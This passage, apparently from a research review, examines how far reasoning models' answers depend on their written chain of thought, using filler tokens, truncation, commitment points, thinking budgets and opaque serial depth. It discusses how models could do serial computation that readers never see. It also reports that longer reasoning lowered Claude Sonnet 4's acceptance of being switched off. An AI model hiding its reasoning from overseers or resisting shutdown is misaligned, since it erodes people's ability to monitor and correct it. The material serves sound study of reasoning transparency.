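Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points on any model or benchmark. As in the bakery example, the model could copy the answer from a sentence that states it. When the chain was cut short, accuracy rose along with the share of problems whose correct answer already appeared in the kept text. With the first 25%, 50% and 75% of the chain, Qwen3-32B scored 13.3%, 33.3% and 60.0% on the 2024 AIME, and the kept text contained the correct answer for 15.8%, 38.3% and 68.3% of the problems.

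Shuffling individual tokens did as much damage as removing the chain, although the answer still appeared intact in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains. The researchers argue that putting the tokens back in order is serial work, which a single forward pass can't do. That may be right, but their Locality result also allows a simpler explanation, which is that models can't read scrambled text because it looks nothing like their training data.

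The same paper covers 22 Qwen3 checkpoints, which are models saved partway through GRPO training. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, a random bit unrelated to the answer or, in one case, a point for correct formatting. The table gives the MATH-500 accuracy of five of the checkpoints.

| Starting model and reward | Training step | Own chain | Filler | Sentences shuffled | Tokens shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
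| Qwen3-4B, correct answers | 25 | 0.891 | 0.258 | 0.891 | 0.328 |
| Qwen3-4B, random | 25 | 0.870 | 0.226 | 0.844 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3-8B, correct answers | 255 | 0.782 | 0.188 | 0.690 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, random | 300 | 0.644 | 0.286 | 0.616 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-8B, random | 285 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 |

He and colleagues plotted 19 of the checkpoints. Filler lowered scores by 0.37 to 0.66 for the six trained on correct answers, and by 0.29 to 0.64 for the 13 trained on random rewards. These ranges aren't a fair comparison of the rewards, because most of the random-reward runs started from weaker base models. The first two rows of the table are a closer match, and their drops were almost the same under either reward, 0.633 and 0.644. But after 25 steps, both models had probably changed little from the model they started from. We can't tell whether GRPO increased their dependence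 without comparing them before and after training, and the paper's table doesn't include the starting models.

The researchers left three checkpoints out of the plot because their forced answers didn't depend on the chain. One is the last row of the table, and the other two scored 0.010 and 0.020 whatever replaced the chain. All three had trained for hundreds of steps on random or format-only rewards, and the correct answer never appeared in their chains. They show that some reinforcement learning can leave a model whose answers don't depend on its chain. The theorem allows this, since a model whose accuracy is no higher than the ceiling need not lose accuracy when its chain is removed.

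### What filler tokens can add

A model doesn't choose filler tokens, so they can't carry results from one pass to the next. They add parallel computation but no sequential steps. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that filler can match a written chain on certain tasks, but a transformer with filler still can't solve problems outside TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) later proved, in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, that a slightly idealised transformer with enough filler can solve every problem in TC0. To solve problems outside TC0, the model has to repeat some of its layers or write tokens it chooses itself.

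Some newer models benefit from filler without special training, unlike the assistant that Lanham and colleagues tested. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that require combining three facts. This result is consistent with the theory, because combining three facts takes only a few steps.

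### How far the bounds reach

The theorems apply as inputs grow without limit, and real problems may be too short for them to matter. A model can multiply elements in pairs, so the depth it needs grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated that 32 layers are enough to recognise regular languages, a class of problems that includes multiplying elements of A5, on inputs of up to 107 symbols. With 80 layers, the maximum is about 440,000. Training may not find these solutions, but depth alone doesn't rule them out. A benchmark such as MATH-500 has no input length that grows, so it has no well-defined formal ceiling.

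Numerical precision also affects the ceiling. Parity, which asks whether a string contains an odd number of ones, has a ceiling of 1/2 if the model stores each value with a fixed number of bits, and the proof doesn't rely on any unproven conjecture. If the number of bits can grow slowly with the input, the ceiling is 1. Small transformers solved parity without a chain of thought in 15 of 18 runs, on strings of up to 256 bits, so the assumption of growing precision seems to fit inputs of this length better.

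In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure a model's depth as the longest sequence of basic operations, such as adding two numbers, that it can perform between one readable token and the next. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, the upper limit is between 4,490 and 11,662. One step of reasoning may take many operations, so these figures don't show how many steps a model can skip writing. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found no open-weight reasoning model above 17,000 on a similar measure, and only slow growth in recent years. The measure depends on the architecture, so ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change it.

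A different architecture could greatly change what a model can do without written reasoning. Some experimental models feed their internal state back in place of a written token, or run the same layers many times. He and colleagues show that their bounds still hold if the number of these hidden steps is fixed. If the number grows with the input, the model can use hidden steps for the serial computation it would otherwise write out, and readers won't see it. Sheffield and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may repeat its layers, though OpenAI's chief scientist has said that its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument* (2026) points out that in some designs with repeated layers, the early layers can read results that the late layers stored for previous tokens. Unwritten steps could therefore build up over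 a whole reply even if the depth per token stays small.

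## Cutting the reasoning short and forcing an answer

Researchers measure how much of its reasoning a model needs by cutting a finished chain of thought at many points and forcing an answer at each one. Erasing the whole chain shows only whether the model needs its reasoning. A thinking budget set in advance can change how a model reasons, but cutting a finished chain can't affect how it was written.

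### The procedure

The researcher first lets the model finish its chain and answer the question. They then keep only the opening part of the chain, add the marker that ends the model's thinking, and force an answer. They repeat this with longer and longer openings, then plot how often the forced answer matches the model's original answer against the fraction of the chain kept. This gives the same kind of curve that Lanham and colleagues drew for prompted models.

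Closing the thinking block lowers scores much less when the model is not also forced to answer immediately. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, replaced the thinking of several R1 models with a sentence saying that they had finished thinking, then let them reply as usual. This lowered MATH-500 scores by about 10 percentage points for the distilled models and about 5 for the full R1. Forcing an answer, as He and colleagues did, lowered scores on the same benchmark by 52 to 60 points. The difference is probably because Zhang and colleagues' models could still work through the problem in the reply, and were prompted to reason step by step.

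The simplest version of the test cuts the chain at a few fixed fractions of its length. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, ran a pilot on MATH-500 with the distilled model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Of the problems the model had solved with the full chain, it still solved over 90% with the first three quarters of the chain, about 75% with the first half, and nearly 50% with the first quarter.

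The researchers conclude that the model gathers most of the information it needs early on. But the averages mix problems the model could answer almost at once with problems it had not yet solved when the chain stopped, so they don't show how far along it was on any particular problem. In the pilot, shorter chains also turned some wrong answers into right ones, which the researchers attribute to overthinking. Some of these corrections could be luck, since a second attempt at a failed problem will sometimes succeed, and the researchers didn't compare truncation with trying again.

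### The commitment point

Cutting after every sentence gives more detail. Suppose a model solves the bakery problem in five sentences and gives these forced answers:

| Last sentence kept | Forced answer |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| "Seven trays of 12 make 84 rolls." | 21 |
| "After the sale, 36 remain." | 9 |
| "36 rolls fill 9 bags." | 9 |
| "Wait, let me check: 9 times 4 is 36, and 36 plus 48 is 84." | 9 |
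| "So the answer is 9." | 9 |

The commitment point comes after the second sentence, because the forced answer never changes after that. The last three sentences are a redundant tail, meaning the model could leave them out and still give the same answer. The tail includes the division by 4, a real step in the solution that the model can do without writing it down.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for this point in the reasoning chains of three models. These were gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained directly by reinforcement learning; Qwen3-14B, which learned from larger models; and Google's Gemma 4 26B. The tasks were MATH-500, the 2025 AIME, ZebraLogic puzzles, and graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond.

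The researchers forced an answer after every sentence and recorded the model's confidence, p, as the probability of the answer's first token. They placed the commitment point at the sentence that raised confidence most:

i* = the sentence i with the largest value of p(i) − p(i − 1)

The same token can begin different answers (a 4 could begin 49 or 420), so they discarded chains in which it did. They counted an earlier answer as a real intermediate guess only if confidence in it was more than halfway from the level without a chain to the level with the full chain.

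In 3,119 chains from gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, which suggests that the model commits suddenly. The definition of the commitment point doesn't show this by itself, because every series of numbers has a largest rise. After that point, confidence stayed above the halfway level in every analysed chain from all three models, so by this measure later sentences essentially never overturned the answer.

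The commitment point varied more between models than between tasks. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Before that point, the reasoning often included other candidate answers. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's chains with at least one intermediate guess were more than twice as long as those with none. Words such as "wait" and "but" opened sentences about equally often before and after the commitment point, so they are a poor indicator that the answer is still undecided.

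These figures exclude chains where the model was already right without reasoning, or where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5, so questions the model could already answer can't explain the tails. But the figures don't describe ordinary use, and the selection of problems differs between models.

*Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026) measured tails without this filter by forcing an answer from the reasoning model Qwen3.5-9B after every 2,048 tokens of thinking, on 3,551 problems. On a set of hard mathematics and specialist questions, 54% of the thinking came after the answer had settled, and on a more varied set it was 64%. In half of the chains, the answer had settled within the first 36% of the chain's length. Wrong answers often settled early too, and the model kept checking them without changing them.

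Lorup searched the chains for explicit statements of the answer, such as "the answer is" or a boxed result. Only 5% to 11% of the tokens came after the model had stated its final answer for good, a much smaller share than forcing an answer had indicated. The model could often give its final answer long before it wrote that answer down as a conclusion.

Researchers can identify a commitment point only once they know the final answer. When Lorup stopped each chain as soon as three forced answers in a row agreed, accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points on the hard set and 2.4 points on the other. In many of those chains, the model would later have revised the answer. A check that finds no mistake counts as redundant because it leaves the answer unchanged, but a model that skipped all its checks would miss the mistakes that some of them catch.

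### Changing the tail

Scalena and colleagues also tested whether the text after the commitment point affects the answer. They took chains that gpt-oss-20b had written for the 2025 AIME, changed some of the numbers by up to 5 in either direction, and forced an answer. They either cut the chain at the commitment point and changed numbers in the text before it, or kept the whole chain and changed only numbers after that point.

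| Share of numbers changed | Answer unchanged, errors before the point | Answer unchanged, errors after the point |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Errors in the earlier text did much more damage. But changing half the numbers in the tail still altered 28% of the answers, so the researchers' term for the tail, "epiphenomenal" (accompanying the answer without affecting it), seems too strong. The model evidently uses the tail when forced to answer, perhaps because the tail restates results and a wrong restatement conflicts with the original.

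The comparison is also slightly uneven because, when the errors came before the commitment point, the researchers removed the tail, where the model might have found the correct numbers again. A third condition, with errors in the opening and an intact tail, would show whether the model can use the tail to recover the answer.

If the reasoning after the commitment point is redundant, stopping there should save tokens with little loss of accuracy. Forcing answers to find that point requires an extra run for every sentence, so Scalena and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's internal activations, to detect it during generation. Stopping where the probe detected it would shorten a typical chain by up to 55%.

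That figure is the best result across models and tasks. Gemma 4 on MATH-500 was one of the cases that reached it, and there the probe fired too early on 16% of chains and missed the commitment point on 25%. With gpt-oss-20b, the saving was 35% on MATH-500 but only 6% on ZebraLogic, where accuracy still fell from 97% to 86%.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied tails in nine open models, some ordinary chat models and some distilled from R1, on seven benchmarks. At each step, they estimated the probability of the correct answer from the model's internal activations. They then checked whether this probability had passed 0.3 and whether the answer had appeared in the chain. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps. They sorted the mismatches into overlapping types, and in 58% of mismatches the chain continued but the internal probability barely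 moved.

To test whether such steps matter, the researchers cut each of 2,088 chains at one of them and forced an answer. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than after a cut at a random step in the same chain, and 2.8 points higher than after a cut one or two steps away. The researchers chose the step where the correct answer had the highest internal probability, which favours this result. A random cut will often fall before the model has found the answer.

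Cutting at the chosen step raised accuracy by 8 points over a nearby cut on a logical deduction benchmark, but made no difference on MATH-500 or GPQA-Diamond. Li and colleagues suggest that on these two harder benchmarks, the model may still be working out the answer at that step.

In a second test, they left the chain at full length and replaced the chosen step with text from another problem's chain. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, compared with about 2 points when they replaced a neighbouring or random step. The chosen steps seem to matter less than others, but even a random step mattered little on average.

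### Three kinds of training compared

Most studies of tails examine one model at a time, but Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared three instruction-tuned models, two models trained by reinforcement learning (Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B), and three models distilled from R1. They asked for an answer before any reasoning and again after each step of the chain. The chain changed the initial answer far more often in distilled models (65%) than in instruction-tuned models (25%) or those trained by reinforcement learning (24%).

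The questions were all multiple choice, and included commonsense questions, stories that require several inferences, sections of the American law school admission test (LSAT) and GPQA. After each reasoning step, Lewis-Lim and colleagues recorded the probability that the model gave to its final answer. For instruction-tuned models, this probability mostly stayed flat, except on hard questions such as those in GPQA. For distilled models, it rose clearly, often with a jump at or near the last step, which suggests that these models needed almost the whole chain of reasoning.

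Of the two models trained by reinforcement learning, Qwen3-32B had mostly flat confidence curves outside GPQA, whereas QwQ-32B's confidence changed more, even when its answer stayed the same. Both changed their answers about as rarely as the instruction-tuned models did, but they corrected a wrong initial answer more often.

The accuracy figures help explain these averages. The table shows the accuracy of the four largest models, all with 32 billion parameters, first without a chain and then with one.

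| Model | Commonsense (CSQA) | LSAT analytical reasoning | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (instruction-tuned) | 87% → 86% | 34% → 36% | 36% → 47% |
| Qwen3-32B (reinforcement learning) | 85% → 84% | 32% → 89% | 42% → 63% |
| QwQ-32B (reinforcement learning) | 84% → 87% | 40% → 93% | 40% → 64% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (distilled) | 19% → 86% | 37% → 80% | 38% → 61% |

The distilled model's score of 19% on CSQA is suspicious, because guessing among the five options would give 20% and the instruction-tuned model from the same Qwen2.5 family scored 87% without a chain. The distilled model probably had much of the same knowledge but failed to use it when asked for an answer straight away. It did much better on the LSAT's reading comprehension questions, scoring 86% without a chain.

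The two smaller distilled models also scored close to chance on most of the tasks when they answered without a chain. The 65% figure may therefore largely reflect how badly distilled models answer before reasoning. Their initial uncertainty on CSQA was also higher, averaging 0.59 compared with 0.13 to 0.14 for the other groups, on a scale from 0 (certain of one option) to 1 (all options equally likely).

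Results on the LSAT's analytical reasoning questions, which are logic puzzles, differ greatly from the 24% average. Without a chain, the instruction-tuned model and the two trained by reinforcement learning all scored between 32% and 40%. With a chain, the instruction-tuned model gained 2 points and the other two gained 57 and 53. On these puzzles, the models trained by reinforcement learning depend on their reasoning far more, because it leads them to correct answers that they can't give directly.

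This fits the theoretical result that the loss from erasing a chain grows with the accuracy the chain provides, if accuracy without it stays low. It is some of the better evidence that reinforcement learning makes models depend more on their written reasoning when problems are hard. But Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B also differ from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

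Li and colleagues examined distillation more closely by pairing three Qwen2.5 models with R1-distilled models of the same size and architecture. They found no consistent difference in how closely the written answer tracked the internal one. Agreement was almost the same at 7 billion parameters, 5.6 points higher for the distilled model at 14 billion, and 10.6 points lower at 32 billion, mostly because of a single benchmark. The share of mismatches in which the written reasoning continued without changing the internal probability was higher for the distilled model at 7 billion parameters (58%, compared with 53%) and lower at 32 billion (37%, compared with 58%).

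### What a forced answer can't show

If a forced answer matches the final one, the rest of the chain may have been redundant. But the question may also have been so easy that the model needed no chain, or the model may have already known the answer, for example from seeing the problem in training. Asking for an answer with no chain identifies both cases but can't separate them. Changing the numbers in the question might separate them, since a memorised answer would then be wrong.

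A model that can answer a problem correctly without a chain of thought may still give a wrong answer when supplied with a chain that ends in one. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested an early checkpoint of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and the final model, which had also gone through preference training and outcome-based reinforcement learning. Both answered ten addition problems correctly without a chain, but the early checkpoint had written a chain for each that ended in a wrong answer. When given these chains, the early checkpoint repeated the wrong answer on all ten problems and the final model on seven.

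Forced answers that differ from the final one are hard to interpret as well, because stopping halfway puts the model in an unfamiliar state. On 100 addition problems with two-digit or four-digit numbers, Dalton compared forced answers at different points in each model's own reasoning:

| Reasoning supplied | Early checkpoint | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% correct | 98% correct |
| First two thirds | 19% correct | 17% correct |
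| All | 89% correct | 95% correct |

Both models could add the numbers without any reasoning, so the final third of the chain wasn't essential, though it looks essential from the last two rows alone. Dalton suggests that an unfinished calculation pushes the model towards an intermediate result, such as the sum of one column. The agreement curve for a task like this is U-shaped, and the model can have the information it needs to answer even in the middle, where agreement is low.

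*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found signs of the same problem by comparing forced answers with the predictions of probes, which were trained to predict a model's final answer from its activations partway through a chain. In distilled R1 models, the probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, while forced answers improved little until late in the chain. The researchers think the forcing prompt may be partly responsible, since the model wouldn't have written that text itself. Lewis-Lim and colleagues' distilled models may also have had difficulty with the forcing prompt.

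The forcing phrase can also make an answer look more settled than it is. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that it pushes the model to commit to an answer that further reasoning might have changed. Because they always took the most likely continuation, their comparison of answers would also miss a step that made another answer more probable without making it the most probable.

### Easy questions and hard mathematics

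When a model reaches its answer depends heavily on the difficulty of the question. Boppana and colleagues tested the full DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recall, and on the harder GPQA-Diamond. They forced the models to answer at points throughout each chain of reasoning, and had another model read the text so far and judge which answer, if any, the reasoning had reached.

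On MMLU-Redux, forced answers usually matched the final answer from the start, while the reader could identify it only later. In 215 of 522 R1 responses, a probe was at least 90% confident of the final answer at every point in the chain. On GPQA-Diamond, both methods began near chance and improved together as the reasoning continued.

Boppana and colleagues measured how much the two methods differed in their rate of improvement over the course of a chain. A value near zero means they improved at the same rate, as they should if the answer emerges along with the text. For R1, the value was 0.505 on MMLU-Redux and 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was smaller for gpt-oss-120b, with values of 0.334 and 0.185. Whether a model seems to depend on its chain can therefore vary with the questions it gets.

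Scalena and colleagues' finding that the model mattered more than the task does not necessarily contradict this. They had already removed the questions that models could answer without reasoning, and those questions account for much of the early commitment on MMLU-Redux.

On hard mathematics problems, models often reach the answer late in their reasoning, as He and colleagues' truncation tests on the 2024 AIME showed. Lorup found that on 124 of 279 competition problems, Qwen3.5-9B was still reasoning when it reached a limit of 32,000 tokens. Letting all the unfinished chains in the hard set continue to 80,000 tokens produced 32 more correct answers.

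Lorup also trained Qwen3.5-9B on its own shortest correct solutions. Across 8,983 test problems, the new model used about a third fewer tokens with almost the same accuracy. On the two sets with forced answers, 86% of the thinking it saved came after the answer had settled. But when both models could think for up to 80,000 tokens, the new model solved 15 fewer of the 279 competition problems.

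## Giving the model a larger or smaller thinking budget

A thinking budget, unlike a cut to a finished chain, can shape the reasoning from the start, because the prompt states the limit or the model has been trained to work within one. On the bakery problem, a model set to low effort might write "84, 36, 9" and answer correctly. Cutting its usual chain to the same length might leave only "Seven trays of 12", and if the model were forced to answer from that, it would probably be wrong.

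Accuracy under a tight budget is therefore a poor measure of how much an answer depended on the original chain. It mainly shows how much a model gains when it can reason for longer. Researchers and developers control the budget in four main ways:

| Device | How it works | Can the model adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| Effort setting | The user chooses a level, such as low or high, or states a number of tokens | Yes, the whole chain may change |
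| Hard cap | Software ends the thinking after a fixed number of tokens | Only if the model has trained with caps |
| Skipped thinking | Software supplies a thinking block that is empty or already closed | Yes, by working in the reply |
| Added "Wait" | Software removes the marker that ends the thinking and inserts "Wait" | Only from that point on |

### Effort settings in closed models

The best-known effort curve comes from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1. One plot shows o1's AIME accuracy rising with the computing power used for reinforcement learning, and another shows the same for thinking. Both plot computing power on a logarithmic scale. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* points out that steady gains in accuracy therefore require exponentially more computing power. If each doubling added five percentage points, for example, going from 50% to 70% would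 take 16 times as much.

The second plot, like Qwen3's budget curve, is good evidence that reasoning tokens help on average, but it doesn't show that the answers follow from the content of those tokens. Extra tokens might also help by giving the model more attempts at the problem, or more computation that doesn't appear in the text.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra by reinforcement learning to think before it answers. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch report, gives only the model's highest score across effort settings on each test, so it doesn't show how scores change with effort.

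Thinking can also raise a model's score by leading it to answer more questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested GPT-5 on FRAMES, a test of factual questions, both at its minimal setting, where it used no reasoning tokens, and with thinking, where it used an average of 675. With thinking, its accuracy rose from 14.6% to 64.9% and its hallucination rate rose from 10.4% to 15.4%. If both rates are shares of all questions, GPT-5 answered only 25% of the questions without thinking and 80% with it. It was right on 58% of the questions it answered without thinking and 81% of those it answered with thinking, so much of the gain came from attempting more questions.

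The benefit of thinking also depends on the type of task. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarises a benchmark on which extra reasoning generally helped with arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games, but often gave little or no benefit on simple factual questions. This pattern isn't reliable, though, because GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose from 20.1% to 41.4% with extra reasoning.

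### Hard caps and the word "Wait"

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues introduced budget forcing in 2025 to reproduce, in an open model called s1-32B, the way o1's accuracy rises with more thinking. They fine-tuned s1 on a small set of long reasoning chains from a stronger model, so it is a distilled model. They shortened its thinking with a hard cap and lengthened it by adding "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop. Accuracy rose with average thinking time on MATH-500, the 2024 AIME and GPQA-Diamond.

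*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tested the cap and the added "Wait" separately and found that the cap produced most of the rise, and perhaps all of it. Adding "Wait" had inconsistent effects. For example, s1's performance improved after the fourth "Wait" and fell after the fifth. Most of the curve therefore shows the effect of stopping a model before it has finished, which is close to what the truncation tests measured.

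Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, used the "Wait" method to extend reasoning much further. They tested three distilled R1 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on GSM-8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME. For one model on GSM-8K, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average chain grew from 385 tokens to 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. Accuracy rose and fell similarly for the other models and benchmarks.

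The researchers argue that even the initial gain is an illusion, because longer thinking mainly makes the answers more varied. They illustrate this with a simple model in which answers lie on a line and follow a bell curve. The reward follows another bell curve centred on the best answer. If d is the distance between the two centres and V is the sum of the two variances, then

expected reward = exp(−d² / 2V) / √(2πV).

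The expected reward is largest when V equals d². For example, if d is 3 and the reward curve has a variance of 1, the expected reward is 0.030 when the model's answers have a variance of 1, 0.081 when their variance is 8, and 0.038 when it is 99. Some extra variety helps because more answers land near the best one, but too much spreads them so widely that fewer do.

This is a doubtful explanation for the gain on GSM-8K. In the simple model, a near miss earns part of the reward, and more varied answers help only when the typical answer is far from the target. On a math problem, a near miss earns no credit, and a random number is rarely correct. The first few additions of "Wait" probably led the models to correct some mistakes.

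The explanation fits the later decline in accuracy better. On MATH-500, the smallest model's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy improved by 1.5%. Entropy then rose to 3.0 as accuracy fell to 78.3%. That is surprisingly high for a model that still gets most problems right, so the measure may include differences in wording as well as in the answers.

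### Skipping the thinking block

In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) made R1-Distill-Qwen-32B skip its thinking as Zhang and colleagues did with other R1 models, by supplying a sentence saying that the thinking was finished. They also added a token limit to compare the model with and without thinking at the same number of tokens.

With a budget of about 700 tokens, the model scored 28.9% with thinking and 51.3% without it on AMC 2023, a set of competition problems. With around 3,500 tokens, thinking gave the higher accuracy on a single attempt. On two benchmarks of formal theorem proving, skipping the thinking made almost no difference to accuracy even without a token limit, and the model used 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens.

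The 700-token result compares a complete short chain of thought with a long one that is often unfinished, so it doesn't show that the thinking was useless. A distilled R1 model has learned to think at length, so a 700-token cap often stops it mid-thought and forces an answer. Without the thinking block, it can spend the same 700 tokens on an orderly solution, which is itself a chain of thought.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to choose between thinking before it answers and answering directly. *AdaptThink* (2025) reports that thinking notably helped only on challenging problems, and introduces an algorithm that trains a model to skip it on easier ones. After such training, the length of a chain partly reflects the difficulty the model has learned to assign to the problem, so comparing long and short chains also means comparing different problems.

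An ideal test would give a chat model and its reasoning counterpart the same number of tokens. Ma and colleagues ran Qwen-32B-Instruct, a chat model with the same architecture as their reasoning model, but didn't limit its tokens. The reasoning model did much better on the AIME and on coding problems, even when it skipped its thinking. Training on long chains seems to have improved the short solutions too, so a reasoning model's advantage can't all come from the thinking it does while answering.

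Comparing two modes of one hybrid model avoids some of the differences between separate models. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), LG trained the chat and reasoning modes of EXAONE 4.0 together, so one set of parameters can answer in either mode. But joint training may carry skills from one mode to the other, which would hide part of the effect of reasoning training.

### More reasoning or more attempts

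A model can use the same tokens for several separate attempts instead of one long chain. If each attempt is independently right 60% of the time, a majority of five attempts will be right 68% of the time, even though no single attempt is more accurate. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reports that smaller models can sometimes outperform much larger ones given the same computing power.

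Ghosal and colleagues compared two ways of using 16,000 tokens per GSM-8K problem, which is enough for about 40 chains of the usual length. When they kept adding "Wait" to a single chain, the smallest model scored about 12 percentage points below its usual accuracy. When they used the tokens for separate chains and took the most common answer, it scored about 10 points above.

This is strong evidence against adding "Wait" repeatedly, but weaker evidence against long reasoning in general. The model had already tried to stop, and nobody had trained it to use the extra tokens. OpenAI's results for the 2024 AIME give a better idea of what training for long reasoning adds:

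| Model | One attempt | Most common answer of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

Voting over 64 attempts raised the score of GPT-4o, a chat model, by only about four percentage points. That left it far below o1's score from a single attempt, so voting can't explain the gap between the models. OpenAI didn't report how many tokens each model used or how well o1 did without reasoning, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap came from o1's written reasoning and how much from better mathematical skills.

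Ma and colleagues used a different measure, pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. If one of a model's four attempts is right, pass@1 is 25% and pass@2 is 50%, because half of the possible pairs include the right attempt. On several benchmarks, skipping the thinking block lowered the distilled model's pass@1, but the gap closed as k increased, and with up to 64 attempts the model could solve about as many problems without the block as with it.

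On these benchmarks, thinking seems to have made each response more reliable without greatly extending the range of problems the model could solve. A long chain might do this by containing several attempts and a choice between them, much like repeated sampling. But later attempts in a chain can use what earlier ones found, and the model has to read the attempts to choose between them. The answer may therefore still depend on the text, even if repeated attempts explain why accuracy rises with the thinking budget.

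### When longer reasoning does harm

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) introduces tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate. In one task, the prompt mentions two items, such as an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statistics or computer code. The model has to say how many fruits there are, and the answer is always 2.

The researchers varied length in two ways. In the controlled setup, they asked for different amounts of thinking, using phrases such as "think harder" and, for most models, a token limit. In the natural setup, they didn't mention a budget, but sampled five responses to each question and ranked them by length.

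When questions included irrelevant statistics, Claude Opus 4 answered almost all of them correctly with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% with long reasoning, in both setups. With five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest, but only in the natural setup. OpenAI's o3 was more stable.

The natural results are harder to interpret because a confused model may write more, so the extra length could be a result of the error. On logic-grid puzzles, the decline was also stronger in the natural setup, and the longest chains often contained repeated second-guessing. The controlled results are better evidence that extra reasoning causes harm, although the models followed the requested budgets only loosely.

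Longer reasoning also changed what Claude Opus 4 based its answers on when it predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours had the strongest correlation with actual grades, at 0.73. As the reasoning budget increased, the model's predictions followed study hours less closely, and sleep and stress more closely. When the prompt included examples of students with their grades, the predictions kept following study hours at every budget.

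These failures are evidence that a model's answer can depend on its written reasoning. If Claude Opus 4 had already chosen "2" and then written a chain that had no effect, a longer chain could not have made the answer wrong. Gema and colleagues also read some of the chains and found that models considered the simple answer before returning to the distractions. They didn't edit the chains, so they can't say which sentences caused the wrong answers.

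The same models kept their high accuracy with longer reasoning on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, so the harm isn't general. Models also differed in how their answers changed with longer reasoning when they were asked whether they would accept being switched off. The share of accepting answers fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for o3, and hardly changed for DeepSeek-R1.

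### Current models with no written reasoning

Recent models do far better with a thinking budget of zero than earlier ones did. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on 37 benchmarks without a chain of thought. On 31 of them, the model had to answer in a single token. The last column of the table below gives OpenAI's own scores for Astra at its best effort setting.

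| Benchmark | GPT-5.5, no reasoning | Astra, no reasoning | Astra, best effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 64% | 89% | 96.0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual patterns) | 28% | 92% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder patterns) | 1% | 55% | 95.0% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | – |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | – |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% | – |

The last two columns come from different setups and partly different questions, so the gaps between them are approximate. Reasoning adds only about 7 percentage points to Astra's score on GPQA-Diamond, but about 40 on ARC-AGI-2. When Boppana and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA-Diamond, its forced answers started near chance and improved as the reasoning progressed. A later model can sometimes answer most of a benchmark without the written reasoning that an earlier model needed.

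The same post estimates Astra's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. Astra's estimated time horizon without reasoning is 8 minutes to 1 hour, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate, based only on mathematics, is 30 minutes.

These figures are uncertain because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to fit a curve. The researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. Without this assumption, the estimate was 2.5 hours. One commenter objected that the assumption was unjustified and that the data supported only a lower limit of about 8 minutes.

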